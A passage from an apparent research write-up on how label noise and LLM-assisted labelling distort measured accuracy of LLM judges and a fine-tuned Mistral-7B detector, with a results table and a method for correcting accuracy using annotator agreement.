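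| Accuracy, % | Clean labels | Random flips | Dissenting annotators | LLM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 74.9 | 66.4 | 70.7 | – |
| LLM judge with three examples | 73.8 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 93.0 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.7 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 68.5 |

For the two LLM judges, the formula predicts scores of 67.4% and 66.7% when labels are flipped at random, about a percentage point above the measured values. The fine-tuned model's score fell further than predicted, perhaps because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold using the labels. Using dissenting annotators' labels lowered scores less than random flips did, probably because people disagree most about items that the detectors were already getting wrong.

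Compared with the clean labels, the LLM's labels raised the score of the judge given three examples by 19 points and lowered the fine-tuned model's by 4, widening the gap between them from about one point to almost 25. LLM help with labelling can therefore give LLM judges an apparent advantage. This is a concern for UniSumEval, where annotators saw Claude's verdicts.

Researchers can estimate random noise by having two people label the same items independently. If each mislabels 5% of items, they will agree on about 90%, and if each mislabels 15%, they will agree on about 75%. Putting the error rate into the formula then gives the metric's true accuracy. At a 15% error rate, for example, a measured accuracy of 78% means a true accuracy of 90%. The correction fails when annotators make the same mistakes, as those for TRIVIA+ seem to have done, or when they follow different rules about outside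 knowledge. In those cases, the same people would have to relabel a mixed sample of old and new summaries under one written rule.
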